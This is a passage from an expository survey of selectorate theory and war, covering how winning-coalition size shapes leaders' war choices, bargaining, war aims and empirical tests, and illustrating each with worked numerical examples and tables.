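Valenzuela Correa and Smith illustrate the argument with the British prime minister Anthony Eden and the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein. In 1956, about 18 months after taking office, Eden joined France and Israel in trying to retake the Suez Canal from Egypt. They failed, and he resigned. In 1990, after about ten years in power, Saddam invaded Kuwait. An American-led alliance drove his army out the next year, but his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed.

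Both outcomes fit the theory, but they also had other causes. Eden was seriously ill, and his party stayed in office under another prime minister, so the voters in its winning coalition did not remove him. Saddam survived partly because the alliance chose not to march on Baghdad. His case is still informative because the people around him preferred him to the alternatives even after about as complete a military defeat as a ruler can suffer without losing his capital.

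A successful strike can help a democratic leader. In June 1981, three weeks before an election, the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin ordered an air strike that destroyed an Iraqi nuclear facility. Other governments condemned it, but his Likud party won about 10,000 more votes than its nearest rival. The theory allows for such attacks when the leader thinks the odds of success are good enough or cares enough about the target.

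The same model implies that autocrats become more tempting targets once they are established. They start disputes more freely but put less effort into them, so an attacker can expect a weaker response from them than from a new autocrat or a democratic leader. Autocrats may therefore fight more often later in their rule, because they start more disputes and because other states are more willing to attack them.

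### Why democracies might not fight each other

*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) combines the predictions about effort and the choice of wars to explain the democratic peace. In its model, because democratic leaders' jobs depend on successful policy, they try harder in war, which makes them unattractive to attack, and they start only wars they expect to win. In a dispute between two democracies, each can expect the other to fight hard, so neither can be confident of victory and both prefer to negotiate.

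The earlier examples show how this works for each pair of governments. Suppose two countries have equal budgets, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A large-coalition government spends 47.6 and a small-coalition government spends 8.3. As before, the large-coalition leader needs an 83 percent chance of winning, and the small-coalition leader needs a 33 percent chance.

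| Attacker | Target | Attacker's chance of winning | Chance the attacker needs | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large coalition | Large coalition | 50% | 83% | No |
| Large coalition | Small coalition | 85% | 83% | Yes |
| Small coalition | Large coalition | 15% | 33% | No |
| Small coalition | Small coalition | 50% | 33% | Yes |

In this example, democracies never fight each other, but they do fight autocracies and usually win. Autocracies fight each other even when each side is equally likely to win. A democracy only just meets the condition for attacking an autocracy, so it would not attack a slightly stronger one.

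A very strong democracy might still attack a weak one. In the example, it would need about five times the other's budget to have an 83 percent chance of winning. But the weaker country's leader also has a large coalition and can't risk losing, so the theory expects her to give in before any fighting starts. The two countries would be at peace only in the sense that they weren't openly fighting. The theory therefore also helps explain cases that norms of compromise could not, such as covert action by powerful democracies against weaker ones.

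Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed the model to explain the democratic peace and related patterns that other researchers had already found. Its fit with those patterns is therefore weak evidence that its mechanism is right, because a different mechanism could also produce them.

Tangerås (2008), in *Democracy, autocracy and the likelihood of international conflict*, gets a similar result by assuming that voters can credibly threaten to punish a leader for a bad outcome, while an autocrat's selectorate can't. In this model, democratic leaders are again more selective about the wars they start and win more of them on average. War is least likely between two democracies, most likely between two autocracies and in between for mixed pairs. A more aggressive policy on one side also makes aggression more attractive to the other. The explanation doesn't require democratic leaders to spend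 more on the war, so evidence that they choose their wars carefully would support both models. Evidence about effort would better distinguish them.

### What changes when the target can bargain

In the 1999 model, the attacker chooses between war and a settlement whose terms are fixed in advance. Arena and Nicoletti object that this gives the target no say. A country that expects to be attacked can offer concessions, and the attacker can demand more from a country that is desperate to avoid war. When Arena and Nicoletti let the two sides bargain in the model, war becomes more likely as the target's winning coalition grows, whereas the 1999 argument depends on the opposite result.

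If both sides knew everything about each other, coalition size would affect only the terms of their settlement. As in Fearon's $100 example, both sides would prefer some settlement to war. A target whose leader would suffer more from war would concede more, but the two countries would still reach a deal. In this kind of bargaining, coalition size can change the likelihood of war only if the challenger is unsure how much the target will concede.

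Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost the challenger 1, so war is worth 49 to the challenger on average. The target is an autocracy whose leader would bear a cost of either 1 or 2, and the challenger doesn't know which. If the challenger demands 51, the target always accepts. If it demands 52, the target accepts only if its leader's cost is 2, and otherwise they fight. Compared with demanding 51, demanding 52 gains the challenger 1 if the target accepts and loses it 2 if they fight. The higher demand is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the leader's cost is 2 is more than two in three.

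Now suppose the target is a democracy. Its leader answers to many more of the people who suffer in a war, so the same uncertain losses weigh three times as heavily on her, and her cost is either 3 or 6. The challenger can safely demand 53 or gamble on 56. Gambling could gain it 3 or lose it 4, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance that her cost is 6 exceeds four in seven, or about 0.57. In general, the threshold is (target's low cost + challenger's cost) / (target's high cost + challenger's cost).

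If the challenger thinks there is a 60 percent chance that war would hurt the target badly, it will make the safe demand of the autocracy, which accepts either way, and the risky demand of the democracy, which accepts only if war would hurt it badly. The autocracy gets peace, while the democracy faces a 40 percent chance of war. A larger coalition makes the democratic leader more eager to avoid war, but it also widens the gap between what she would concede if war would hurt badly and what she would concede if it would not, which gives the challenger more reason to risk the larger demand.

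The 1999 model predicts that the democracy would fight harder. That would get it a better deal, but it wouldn't make the challenger less willing to gamble. Suppose the democracy's effort cuts the challenger's chance of winning from 50 to 15 percent. War is then worth 14 to the challenger, the safe demand is 18 and the risky demand is 21. All three figures have fallen by 35, so the challenger still stands to gain 3 or lose 4 by gambling, and the threshold remains 0.57. Fighting harder prevents the crisis only if the challenger would do worse in a war than under the existing division, because the challenger's threat to fight then isn't credible.

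A better defence of the democratic peace is that outsiders know more about democracies. Newspapers, opinion polls and parliamentary debates may show a challenger roughly how much a war would hurt the government. Suppose this evidence lets the challenger narrow the democratic leader's possible costs from 3 or 6 to 4.5 or 6. The challenger can now safely demand 54.5, so taking the risk of demanding 56 could gain it only 1.5 and lose it 5.5. The threshold rises to 0.79, well above the autocracy's 0.67, so the democracy is now less likely than the autocracy to end up in a war.

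Whether a large coalition makes war more or less likely therefore depends on how much the government also reveals. Democracies usually have both large coalitions and a free press, but the theory's core assumptions are about the coalition. A government could need many supporters and still keep its military plans and its estimates of a war's costs secret. If transparency is what keeps democracies from fighting each other, coalition size is at most an indirect cause of that peace.

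This objection most weakens the claim about pairs of democracies. The R/W rule describes what a leader does once a war has started, so it doesn't depend on how the two sides bargained beforehand. A leader who is likely to lose office after a defeat still has reason to want good odds of winning, although a rival who knows this can demand more from her.

The effect of regime type on bargaining can also depend on what is in dispute. *Dyadic Conflict* (Krainin and Ramsay 2018) models a disputed good that has a public part and a private part, such as rents that only some people receive. It argues that different kinds of government can behave differently in similar circumstances only if they prefer different settlements. If so, a leader who answers to a few generals may reject a deal because it provides security but no rents, even though a leader who answers to millions would accept it.

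## What leaders fight for and what terms they accept

The R/W rule treats victory as a public good, worth the same amount v to every supporter whatever the coalition's size. That assumption fits a war to end a threat, but not a war for oil or land that the leader can hand out. Fearon (2008) points out in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* that the theory's results on war depend heavily on assuming that the winning coalition can't take a disproportionate share of the gains.

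The rule changes if victory also brings plunder worth L dollars, which the leader divides among her W supporters. Each supporter then gets v + L/W from winning and R/W if the leader gives up, so they prefer the war effort when vW + L is greater than R. If R is $10 billion and the plunder is worth $12 billion, even a coalition of 1,000 wants to win, because each member forgoes $10 million to receive $12 million. A larger coalition still makes effort more likely, but the leader of a small coalition may fight hard for plunder even though she would make little effort for security.

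### What counts as a private-benefit war

A *private-benefit war* is one in which the leader, when she decides to fight, expects over half of the gains to be private goods, which go only to her and the winning coalition. A safer border is not a private good, because coalition members benefit from it as residents, like everyone else. In a war for security, the main expected gain is the end of a threat, and in a war for policy, it is a change in another government's behavior, such as ending its support for rebels. A leader who fights for such a change out of personal conviction is not fighting a private-benefit war, because the new policy would affect everyone.

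Territory is harder to classify because one piece of land can provide both private and public goods. Krainin and Ramsay show this with a neutral zone that Kuwait and the sultanate that later became Saudi Arabia agreed to share in 1922. The zone attracted little interest until prospectors found oil nearby in 1938. The two governments later divided the land and made a separate agreement on oil exploration. Elites took most of the oil income, while a clear border gave both populations security and settled legal rights.

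A war between the two countries over the zone in 1922 would have been a war over a border. A war for the same land after 1938 could have been a private-benefit war, but that would have depended on who received the oil income, since a government can also put such income into a national pension fund, as Norway does. To classify a war for territory, an observer therefore has to know who would receive the territory's income.

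A related test in Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* is the decision-maker's political bias (B), which is her share of the gains from war divided by her share of what the country puts at risk. A junta that would take 60 percent of the spoils but owns 20 percent of the country's wealth has a bias of 3. A democratic leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

Bias measures whether a leader wants wars that would be bad for her country, not who gets most of the gains. It is the leader's share of the spoils divided by her share of the wealth at risk. A king who would take 90 percent of the spoils and owns 90 percent of the country could start a private-benefit war, but his bias is only 1, so he weighs the risks as the country would. A president who would take 10 percent of the spoils and has 1 percent of the wealth at risk has a bias of 10, even though most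 of the gains would go to other people.

### Why some leaders want land and others want policy

In Fearon's model, the value of conquered territory depends on how the conqueror would tax the people who live there. An autocrat taxes them as heavily as he can. Citizens of a full democracy give the conquered people equal rights and so gain no revenue from exploiting them. Citizens of what Fearon calls a colonialist democracy tax them as a dictator would and share the proceeds.

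Suppose two countries each produce 100 a year and spend 10 on arms, and each government can collect at most 40 percent of production in tax. A war permanently destroys a tenth of production in both countries, and the winner takes over the loser and no longer needs an army.

| Who receives the income | Armed peace | After winning | After losing to an autocrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat | 30 | 72 | 0 |
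| Citizens of a full democracy | 90 | 90 | 54 |
| Citizens of a colonialist democracy | 90 | 126 | 54 |

In this example, the full democracy gains nothing from a war even if it is certain to win. It would gain from winning if the autocrat's army forced it to spend 20 on arms, because victory would then raise its citizens' income from 80 to 90. Two full democracies have no reason to arm against each other or to fight.

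The result for full democracies depends on citizens being willing to treat conquered people as equals, and the history of colonial conquest shows that citizens often weren't. The colonialist democracy in the table gains a good deal from conquest. Its war would be predatory but not a private-benefit war, because the proceeds go to all its citizens rather than to the leader's supporters.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue in *Selection institutions and war aims* (2006) that leaders with small coalitions are more likely to seek territory because it adds to the state's resources. A leader who would have to split the extra revenue among millions of supporters gains less from it, so she has more reason to fight for a change in policy, which benefits many people at once.

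Policy concessions are harder to secure than land. A victor's army can hold a captured province whatever the enemy government thinks, but a government that promises to stop arming rebels can start again when that army goes home. Morrow and colleagues argue that leaders with large coalitions are therefore more willing to continue a war until they remove the enemy leader.

Suppose a victor values a concession at 100 and thinks the enemy leader has a 40 percent chance of honouring it and a replacement an 80 percent chance. Removing the leader is then worth 40 to her, so she should fight on if she would lose less than that by continuing the war. Removing the leader would be worth much less if she had fought for a province she already occupies.

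Iraq fits the argument only in part. In 1991, the American-led alliance left Saddam Hussein in power on condition that Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The alliance stopped fighting even though this was a demand about policy. The United States invaded in 2003 and removed him, saying that he had not complied. Investigators then found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. If a victor can't check whether the loser has kept a promise, it may go to war even when the loser has largely kept it.

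Morrow and colleagues tested their hypotheses on the Militarized Interstate Dispute data set, a standard catalogue of threats and uses of force between states, and found only "some support". Most of these disputes never become wars, so they are more useful for studying what leaders want than when victors fight on to remove an enemy leader.

### Why plunderers want fewer allies

An ally improves a leader's chance of winning but may want part of the gains. In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015), Graham, Gartzke and Fariss suggest that democracies may give up less when they fight alongside other states, because victors can share the gains democracies want without each getting less.

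Suppose a leader has a 60 percent chance of winning plunder worth 100. An equally strong ally would raise her chance to 85 percent but take half the plunder, so her expected gain would fall from 60 to 42.5. If she instead wanted the enemy to stop supporting rebels, and the ally wanted the same, both would get the full benefit and her expected gain would rise to 85. An ally that takes half the spoils is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the chance of winning or greatly reduces the cost of the war.

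Leaders who seek spoils still find allies when they can't win alone or can easily divide what they take. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed in 1939 on how to partition Poland. When states fight for policy, each ally benefits from victory even if it contributes little, so each has reason to leave the fighting to the others.

### Which defeated leaders can keep their promises

Suppose a victor demands a trade concession that costs each resident of the defeated country $50 a year. A leader who needs 1,000 supporters can compensate them all for $50,000 a year, while one who needs five million would have to spend $250 million. A defeated autocrat's promise to comply is therefore more credible than a defeated democratic leader's, as long as the victor leaves the autocrat enough money to pay her supporters. Voters may throw out the democratic leader for keeping the agreement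 and elect someone who has promised to break it.

The theory therefore implies that a large-coalition victor has more reason to depose a defeated democratic leader than a defeated autocrat. Few wars can test this, because it also predicts that the weaker of two democracies will give in before the fighting starts.

An autocrat who can impose an unpopular policy she promised to a victor can also abandon it without asking many people. The victor therefore needs lasting leverage over her, such as aid it can withdraw or troops it can send back.

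This gives even a democratic victor a reason to prefer a cooperative dictator to a democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, argue that intervening leaders care about the policies that affect their political survival and about which kind of government in the other country will provide those policies. They predicted that military intervention would usually do little for democracy and often set it back. They tested hypotheses about interventions by democracies, autocracies and the United Nations by comparing each country's path with the one they would have expected without intervention, and found strong support.

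In Fearon's model, the opposite policy is better, because a democracy that turns a defeated autocracy into another democracy no longer has to arm against it. West Germany and Japan after 1945 fit his model better, although American troops stayed in both. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's findings suggest that such cases are unusual. But their comparison depends on estimating what would have happened without an intervention, which is hard for countries troubled enough to attract one.

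### When a payment can prevent war

A rival can also offer a leader money or land before the fighting starts. For example, two equally strong countries might each have wealth of 100. War costs each of them 5, and the loser also gives the winner 20. Each country can expect to gain 10 and lose 15, so war would leave both worse off by 5 on average.

A leader with a bias of B counts the gain as 10B, so she wants war if B is above 1.5. Her rival, if unbiased, expects a net loss of 5 from war and will pay up to 5 to avoid it. Jackson and Morelli assume that the leader takes the same share of this payment as of the spoils. To accept peace, she then needs her country to be paid at least 10 − 15/B, which is 2.5 if her bias is 2 and 5 if her bias is 3. If her bias is above 3, she wants more than the rival will pay, and they fight even though both know the odds.

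In Fearon's $100 example, a deal was possible even when one leader bore none of the costs of war, because both sides wanted the same disputed sum. Here each country also risks its own wealth. A strongly biased leader counts most of what she could win but little of what her country could lose, so she asks for more than the war would cost her rival.

A direct payment to the leader's circle can prevent a war where a payment to the country fails. Suppose a junta would take 40 percent of the spoils and has 10 percent of the country's wealth at risk, which gives it a bias of 4. The country would have to receive 6.25 for the junta to get the 2.5 it needs. The rival won't pay 6.25, but it would pay the junta 2.5 directly. The junta's citizens would receive none of the money but would avoid a war that would cost them 7.5 on average. This assumes that the junta doesn't take the money and attack anyway.

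The leader's own government could also pay the people who would profit from war to accept peace. Davis therefore argues in *War as a Redistributive Problem* that unequal benefits can cause war only if moving money between groups at home is costly. If it costs nothing, a government does best to choose whichever of war or peace is worth more in total and then divide the gains, however much more it cares about arms makers than about soldiers.

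Suppose a government gives the beneficiaries of war three times as much weight as the beneficiaries of peace, and wastes half of any money it moves between them. If the war's outcome is certain, Davis's model implies that the government will choose peace only if it is worth about 41 percent more than war. If the government wastes money only when taking it from the beneficiaries of war, it will accept a peace worth about 16 percent less than war. Governments therefore have more reason to fight when they can easily spread the gains from war but can't easily pay off the people who want it.

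Krainin and Ramsay likewise find that taxes on elites can make war more or less likely, depending on when elites pay them. Elites have the least reason to fight if they keep their privileges in peacetime but would lose the spoils of war to taxes.

### What peace costs and who receives it

In Krainin and Ramsay's model, two countries bargain simultaneously over the public and private parts of a disputed good, and only elites receive the private part. In the 2022 version, they call the public part a club good, presumably because one country can keep it from the other's residents.

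Suppose the countries dispute a border district and the oil under it. Control of the district is worth $1,000 to each resident of the country that holds it, and the countries can divide this benefit between them. The oil is worth $100 million in total. Home has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each person $100. Foreign's elite, which has 200,000 members, offers Home the least it will accept.

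If 100 people rule Home, each can expect $500,400 from war: half of $1,000 and half of a $1 million share of the oil, less $100. Foreign can buy peace by giving them a little over $50 million of the oil. The price changes with the number of people who decide:

| Who decides for Home | What Home receives | Value to each ordinary resident of Home | Cost to each member of Foreign's elite |
|---|---|---|---|
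| 100 people | $50.04 million of oil | $0 | $250 |
| 100,000 people | $90 million of oil | $0 | $450 |
| 400,000 people | 52.5% of the border benefit | $525 | $525 |
| All voters | 40% of the border benefit | $400 | $400 |

Foreign pays in oil as long as Home's elite is no larger than its own. With 400,000 people in Home's elite, giving each member a dollar of oil would cost each member of Foreign's elite two dollars, so Foreign instead gives up part of the border benefit, which everyone in Home shares. Home's ordinary residents do slightly better under this broad elite than in a democracy, because the elite's members could win oil in a war and so demand more for peace than voters would.

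These prices assume that Foreign knows Home's strength. If Home might be weak, with only a 30 percent chance of winning, Foreign can gamble on a lower offer that a strong Home would reject. The table shows how sure Foreign must be that Home is weak before the gamble is worthwhile:

| Who decides for Home | Oil worth $100 million | Oil worth $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 86% | 75% |
| All voters | 69% | 78% |

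More oil makes war more likely if a junta rules Home. The junta demands more when the oil is worth more, so Foreign gains more if the junta accepts a low offer and loses no more than before if the junta rejects it. If voters decide, Foreign keeps all the oil in peacetime, so more oil gives it more to lose in a war. Foreign therefore runs a lower risk of war with a junta than with a democracy when the oil field is small, and a higher risk when it is large.

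Krainin and Ramsay tested this on 5,832 yearly observations of territorial claims by non-democratic governments between 1816 and 2001, excluding the world wars and the Cold War. In their simplest comparison, claims against other non-democracies led to deadly clashes in 0.8 percent of years if the territory had no valuable natural resources and 2.3 percent if it did. For claims against democracies, the rate was about 0.1 percent in both cases. The higher rate for resource-rich territory in claims against non-democracies supports the model. Claims against democracies did not show the decline the model predicts, although their rate was already so close to zero that it could hardly have fallen.

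Krainin and Ramsay also compared autocracies dominated by one person with those run by a party or junta, using territorial claims from 1946 to 2001. Deadly clashes were 5.1 percentage points less common over resource-rich land when a one-person regime made the claim, and 12.4 points more common when a party or junta did. Both results match the model, but they rest on only 26 and 13 claims, respectively, and the second shrank to an insignificant 1.9 points after they accounted for military strength and shared borders.

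A small winning coalition often, but not always, makes peace cheaper to buy. In the border example, peace with the 100-member junta costs Foreign's elite less than peace with a democracy only while the oil is worth less than about $160 million. If Foreign is a democracy whose voters would never have seen the oil money, paying the junta costs those voters nothing. The saving comes at the expense of Home's residents. If Home has 10 million people, a settlement they could vote on would have given them border benefits worth $4 billion in total, whereas the settlement with the junta gives 100 people about $500,000 each.

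## What the record of wars shows about coalition size

The theory's four developers designed their model of war to fit known patterns, so predictions that nobody had checked before are a fairer test of it. In 2004 they tested five such predictions with data on up to about 140 states from 1816 to 1993. The predictions covered how carefully leaders choose their fights, how hard they try in long wars, and how soon they shrink the army afterwards.

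### Choosing wars and fighting them

A leader who chooses her wars carefully often fights when she is likely to win and seldom when the odds are even, while a less careful leader fights about as often in both cases. The theory's developers therefore checked whether better odds made war more likely, and whether this effect was stronger for leaders with large coalitions.

The theory's developers found that large-coalition leaders were reluctant to go to war unless the odds were overwhelmingly in their favour. These leaders were also selective about disputes short of war, but less so, as the theory predicts. The odds of winning made no clear difference to whether small-coalition leaders entered wars or lesser disputes. The results were the same whether the developers measured the odds on a continuous scale or only checked whether the odds passed a threshold. The results also changed little when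 the developers allowed for lasting differences between countries.

The result for small-coalition leaders goes further than the theory, which gives leaders no reason to ignore the odds altogether. Even the autocrat in the earlier example wanted at least a 33 percent chance of winning. Autocrats may misjudge their odds because their advisers are afraid to bring bad news. They would then be careful but badly informed, which is a different problem from being likely to keep power after a defeat.

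In wars that did not end quickly, democracies tried harder than autocracies. The prediction is about long wars because a short one, like the war of June 1967, is over before a government can raise taxes or build tanks. The results were similar with several measures of economic development, including energy use and iron and steel production, which makes it less likely that democracies tried harder only because they are often rich and can afford to spend more. It is harder to rule out that democracies with small peacetime armies have more room to expand them.

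Democracies also demobilized much more slowly after a war. This fits the claim that large-coalition leaders fight for policies, because a victor may need troops to make a defeated government keep its promises. But the political scientist Bruce Russett had seen a similar pattern in the United States in the 1960s, so this prediction was less new than the others. Arms makers lobbying to keep their contracts could also slow demobilization.

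Peace Science Digest describes a study of which wars leaders choose and how much effort they put into them, set in an artificial world where the researcher could vary the share of democracies. About 70 percent of conflicts between autocratic leaders ended in war, compared with nearly a third of those between a democratic and an autocratic leader and 2.5 percent of those between democratic leaders. Democratic leaders also outspent autocratic ones in difficult wars. However, adding democracies made the artificial world as a whole more peaceful only once they were a majority. These results show what can follow from the theory's incentives, but they are not evidence that real leaders respond to them.

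### How disputes change with a leader's time in office

Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested a newer prediction, that autocrats start more disputes as their supporters become more secure and more loyal. They used 156,514 monthly observations of leaders in 178 states from 1840 to 2014, each recording whether the leader's country entered a militarized dispute that month and on which side. They allowed the risk of a dispute to vary over a leader's time in office and controlled for each state's power.

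Their estimates imply the following changes in the odds of a dispute between a leader's first month and tenth year:

| Type of dispute | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Leader starts a dispute | +43% | −26% |
| Leader starts a dispute that turns violent | +68% | −43% |
| Country is the target of a dispute | +1% | −7% |
| Country is the target of a violent dispute | −5% | −21% |

The first two rows support the prediction about autocrats. New leaders start disputes at about the same rate in both kinds of government, and the rates diverge only later. This fits the version of the theory in which a leader gradually learns whom she can trust. It fits the original version less well, because in that version a new autocrat's coalition is fully loyal from the start.

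The theory also predicts that democratic leaders will start disputes at a constant rate, but the table shows them starting fewer over time. Valenzuela Correa and Smith suggest that leaders deal first with the issues they care about most, so they have fewer reasons for a dispute later. The decline in disputes of all kinds disappears when the researchers allow for lasting differences between countries and for events that affect all countries in a given year. With these adjustments, an autocrat's monthly chance of starting a dispute still rises by about 0.3 percentage points over ten years. That is a substantial increase, since leaders start disputes in no more than about one month in 40.

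Another failed prediction is that established autocrats should be tempting targets because they put less effort into disputes. The odds that another state targets them barely change. Valenzuela Correa and Smith say the pattern is weaker for targets because leaders have less control over other states' decisions. This explains why a leader's own security might not affect how often others challenge her, but it doesn't explain why challengers show no sign of responding to an established autocrat's weak effort, as the theory predicts they should.

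The rise in disputes started by autocrats also doesn't last. The same estimates imply that it peaks after about 11 years, and by year 20 an autocrat's odds of starting a dispute are only 19 percent above their initial level. Few leaders stay that long, so the later figures are uncertain. But the pattern resembles one proposed by the political scientist Daehee Bak, who divides autocrats' rule into an early power struggle, a period of consolidation and a decline, and expects most conflict in the middle period. The selectorate model has no such decline, because in it supporters only become more secure with time.

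Autocrats who last ten years may also differ from those who fall after two. For example, they may have had more control over the army from the start, or won an early war that kept them in power. Comparing leaders of the same country does not remove this problem, because a country can have both weak and strong rulers.

A country's power matters more to whether it starts a dispute than its leader's time in office does. An autocracy with a tenth of the world's military and industrial capacity has about 3.6 times the odds of starting a dispute that an autocracy with almost none has. In 105 democracies between 1945 and 2014, Valenzuela Correa and Smith found no robust link between approaching elections and disputes. This finding is compatible with the theory, which predicts that elections make some leaders bolder and others more cautious, but it provides little support because the theory would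 also be compatible with a link.

### Whether W explains more than democracy does

Valenzuela Correa and Smith used democracy as a proxy for the size of the winning coalition, which they did not measure directly. They called a country a large-coalition system if it scored more than 7 on Polity, a widely used scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Their results therefore show how democracies differ from other governments, but many things besides coalition size could explain the difference, such as a free press or independent courts.

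The developers' original measure of W has a similar problem because they derived it mostly from Polity. A country gets one point if the military does not run the government, one if the chief executive does not inherit the post or win it unopposed, one if the post is open to people outside a ruling family, and one if political competition is free and regular. W is the total divided by four. None of the four criteria counts supporters, so the measure can't distinguish a junta that depends on six officers from one that depends on 60.

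W and democracy have a correlation of about 0.8 in these data, where 1 would mean they always move together. *The Logic of Political Survival* used a technique called residualization to try to show that W matters even after accounting for democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that this technique does not account for democracy at all.

Suppose there are 100 countries. Of these, 45 are democracies with large coalitions, 45 are autocracies with small ones, five are democracies with small coalitions and five are autocracies with large ones. The correlation is again 0.8. Democracies spend $10 more per person on schools than autocracies, and coalition size makes no difference.

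If a researcher ignores democracy, a large coalition appears to raise spending by $8. Nine tenths of the large-coalition countries are democracies, so on average they spend $9 more than an autocracy does, while the small-coalition countries spend only $1 more. An ordinary regression that includes both W and democracy compares countries with the same kind of government and correctly finds that W has no effect.

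Residualization replaces each country's democracy score with the part of it that W can't predict. Everything the two variables share then counts as the effect of W, so the estimate is $8 again, the same as if the researcher had left democracy out. The result appears to account for democracy because the regression includes a variable with that name.

Clarke and Stone repeated the book's main tests using the original values of the democracy scores, national income and other variables that the developers had residualized. Of 70 estimated effects of W or of W relative to S, 28 were no longer statistically significant and five were significant in the opposite direction, together 47 percent of the total. Residualization had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70 cases.

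For example, the theory's developers reported that governments with the largest coalitions spent about 2.3 percentage points more of national income than those with the smallest. The corrected estimate was 4.5 points less. They also found that people in countries with the largest coalitions lived 13.5 years longer, an estimate Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too high.

Almost all of these tests concerned domestic matters such as spending, health and corruption, but the book also treated peace as a public good and tested whether governments with large coalitions were at war less often. In both versions of the corrected test, the effect of coalition size (W) reversed, and in one version the reversed effect was statistically significant. So among equally democratic countries, those with larger coalitions were, if anything, at war more often.

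This result counts against the claim that leaders with large coalitions provide peace just as they provide clean water. It does less damage to the theory's other predictions about war, because a large-coalition leader who fights only when she is likely to win may still fight often, for example if she leads a strong democracy surrounded by weak autocracies. Testing those predictions would require the same correction, along with data on the odds of victory and on effort.

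The developers accepted the criticism. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) stopped using residualization and ran new tests that accounted for elements of democracy other than W. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of them, it explained more of the differences between countries than the other elements of democracy did.

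The two sides reached different results partly because they held different things constant. Clarke and Stone used the whole democracy score, which shares some components with W. In the example with 100 countries, that leaves only the ten unusual ones as evidence of whether W matters, and those ten may be unusual in other ways. Morrow and colleagues separated W from the rest of democracy. This makes sense if a larger coalition makes leaders tolerate a free press and honest courts, because holding those constant would hide part of W's effect. If courts and newspapers instead make leaders depend on more people, this method would attribute some of their effects to W.

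Clarke and Stone checked whether the overlap between W and democracy made their estimates unreliable and found that it did not. When they tried a different measure of W relative to S, they got ten significant results against the theory, 17 insignificant ones and only two significant results in its favour. But they acknowledged that the theory could be right and the data too crude to show it.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, addressed the problem of crude data by building a new measure of W from V-Dem, a database in which country experts rate many features of political systems. They tested how well it and eight common measures of regime type accounted for 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally did best, including when they looked only at democracies or only at autocracies.

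The comparison among autocracies is the most informative because none of those governments holds free elections, so coalition size can't simply be a proxy for democracy. But none of the 30 policies was about war, and a measure that predicts roads or corruption well may still predict little about which wars leaders choose.

### Counting supporters directly

Institutions are an indirect guide to how many supporters a ruler needs. In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 country experts to identify the groups that kept each government in power and estimate their size. Their data set covers about 2,000 political regimes in almost 200 countries between 1789 and 2020.

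On average, autocracies had smaller support coalitions than democracies, but their size varied widely among autocracies. Differences in autocracies' institutions explained only part of this variation. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that researchers who infer coalition size from institutions introduce considerable error. Random errors usually make the effect of coalition size look weaker than it is. Systematic errors, which can arise if experts overlook the supporters of secretive governments, can bias the estimated effect in either direction.

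The new data do not quite measure W either. Knutsen and colleagues count the supporters of a *regime* (the rules by which a country chooses its leaders) whose withdrawal would make it much more likely to fall. This group is nearly the same as W in a military dictatorship, where the junta's wishes are the rules, but it can be very different in a democracy. An opposition voter who would defend free elections belongs to the regime's support coalition, but the president does not need her vote.

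Another proposal measures W by the share of the population that belongs to ethnic groups represented in the government, and S by the share that belongs to groups free from political discrimination. This gives a finer scale than the original five values of W. It also prevents W from exceeding S, which happens in some of the older data even though it should be impossible. However, it counts every member of a group equally, so an Alawite farmer in Syria under the Assads would count toward the winning coalition as much as an Alawite general.

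Autocracies' support coalitions grew during the twentieth century and came to include more social groups, according to Knutsen and colleagues. Researchers could use their figures to test whether a dictatorship became more careful about war as it came to depend on more people. This would test the theory better than comparing dictatorships with democracies, because elections and press freedom would vary less.

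### Why some dictators fight more than others

Researchers have already compared autocracies more simply by sorting them into types. In a *personalist* regime, one ruler controls appointments and policy, and no party or group of officers can reliably restrain him. Mark Peceny and Christopher Butler argued in 2004 that such rulers were especially prone to conflict and that selectorate theory explained why. A personalist ruler depends on a handful of relatives and associates, while the leader of a single-party state has to satisfy a larger party elite.

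Jessica Weeks gave another explanation in 2012. She divided autocracies by whether one person dominates the government and whether its leaders are civilians or soldiers. She found that civilian regimes with a strong party elite, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did. Regimes dominated by one person started more, as Peceny and Butler would expect. So did juntas in which officers shared power, such as the one that ruled Argentina when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982.

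Juntas are a problem for an explanation based on coalition size because they fight more than party leaderships, though both can depend on a few dozen people. Weeks argued that a leader's willingness to fight depends on whether the people around him can punish him and what they think of war. Party officials can remove a leader who starts a foolish war and usually have no special liking for force. Officers can also remove him, but their training makes them more likely to see force as necessary and effective. A personalist ruler has little to fear from the people around him and may have risen to power because he was unusually ambitious and violent.

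A defender of selectorate theory can reply that a ruling party's coalition extends well beyond its top committee, so it may be larger than a junta's. The wide variation that Knutsen and colleagues found makes this possible, but it also weakens Peceny and Butler's argument, which infers coalition size from regime type. Neither side can settle the question without measuring coalition size separately from regime type.

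The two explanations also overlap. In Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model, a leader's safety depends partly on how hard she is to remove. Party officials can vote a leader out at a meeting much more easily than they can organise a coup against a ruler who controls the secret police. A leader with 20 supporters who can easily remove her may therefore be more careful than one with 200 supporters who can't. Weeks's evidence suggests that researchers should measure how hard it is to remove a leader as well as count her supporters.

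Personalist rulers may not be more warlike in every kind of dispute, since they were less warlike in Krainin and Ramsay's small sample of claims to resource-rich land.

### What a lost war costs a leader

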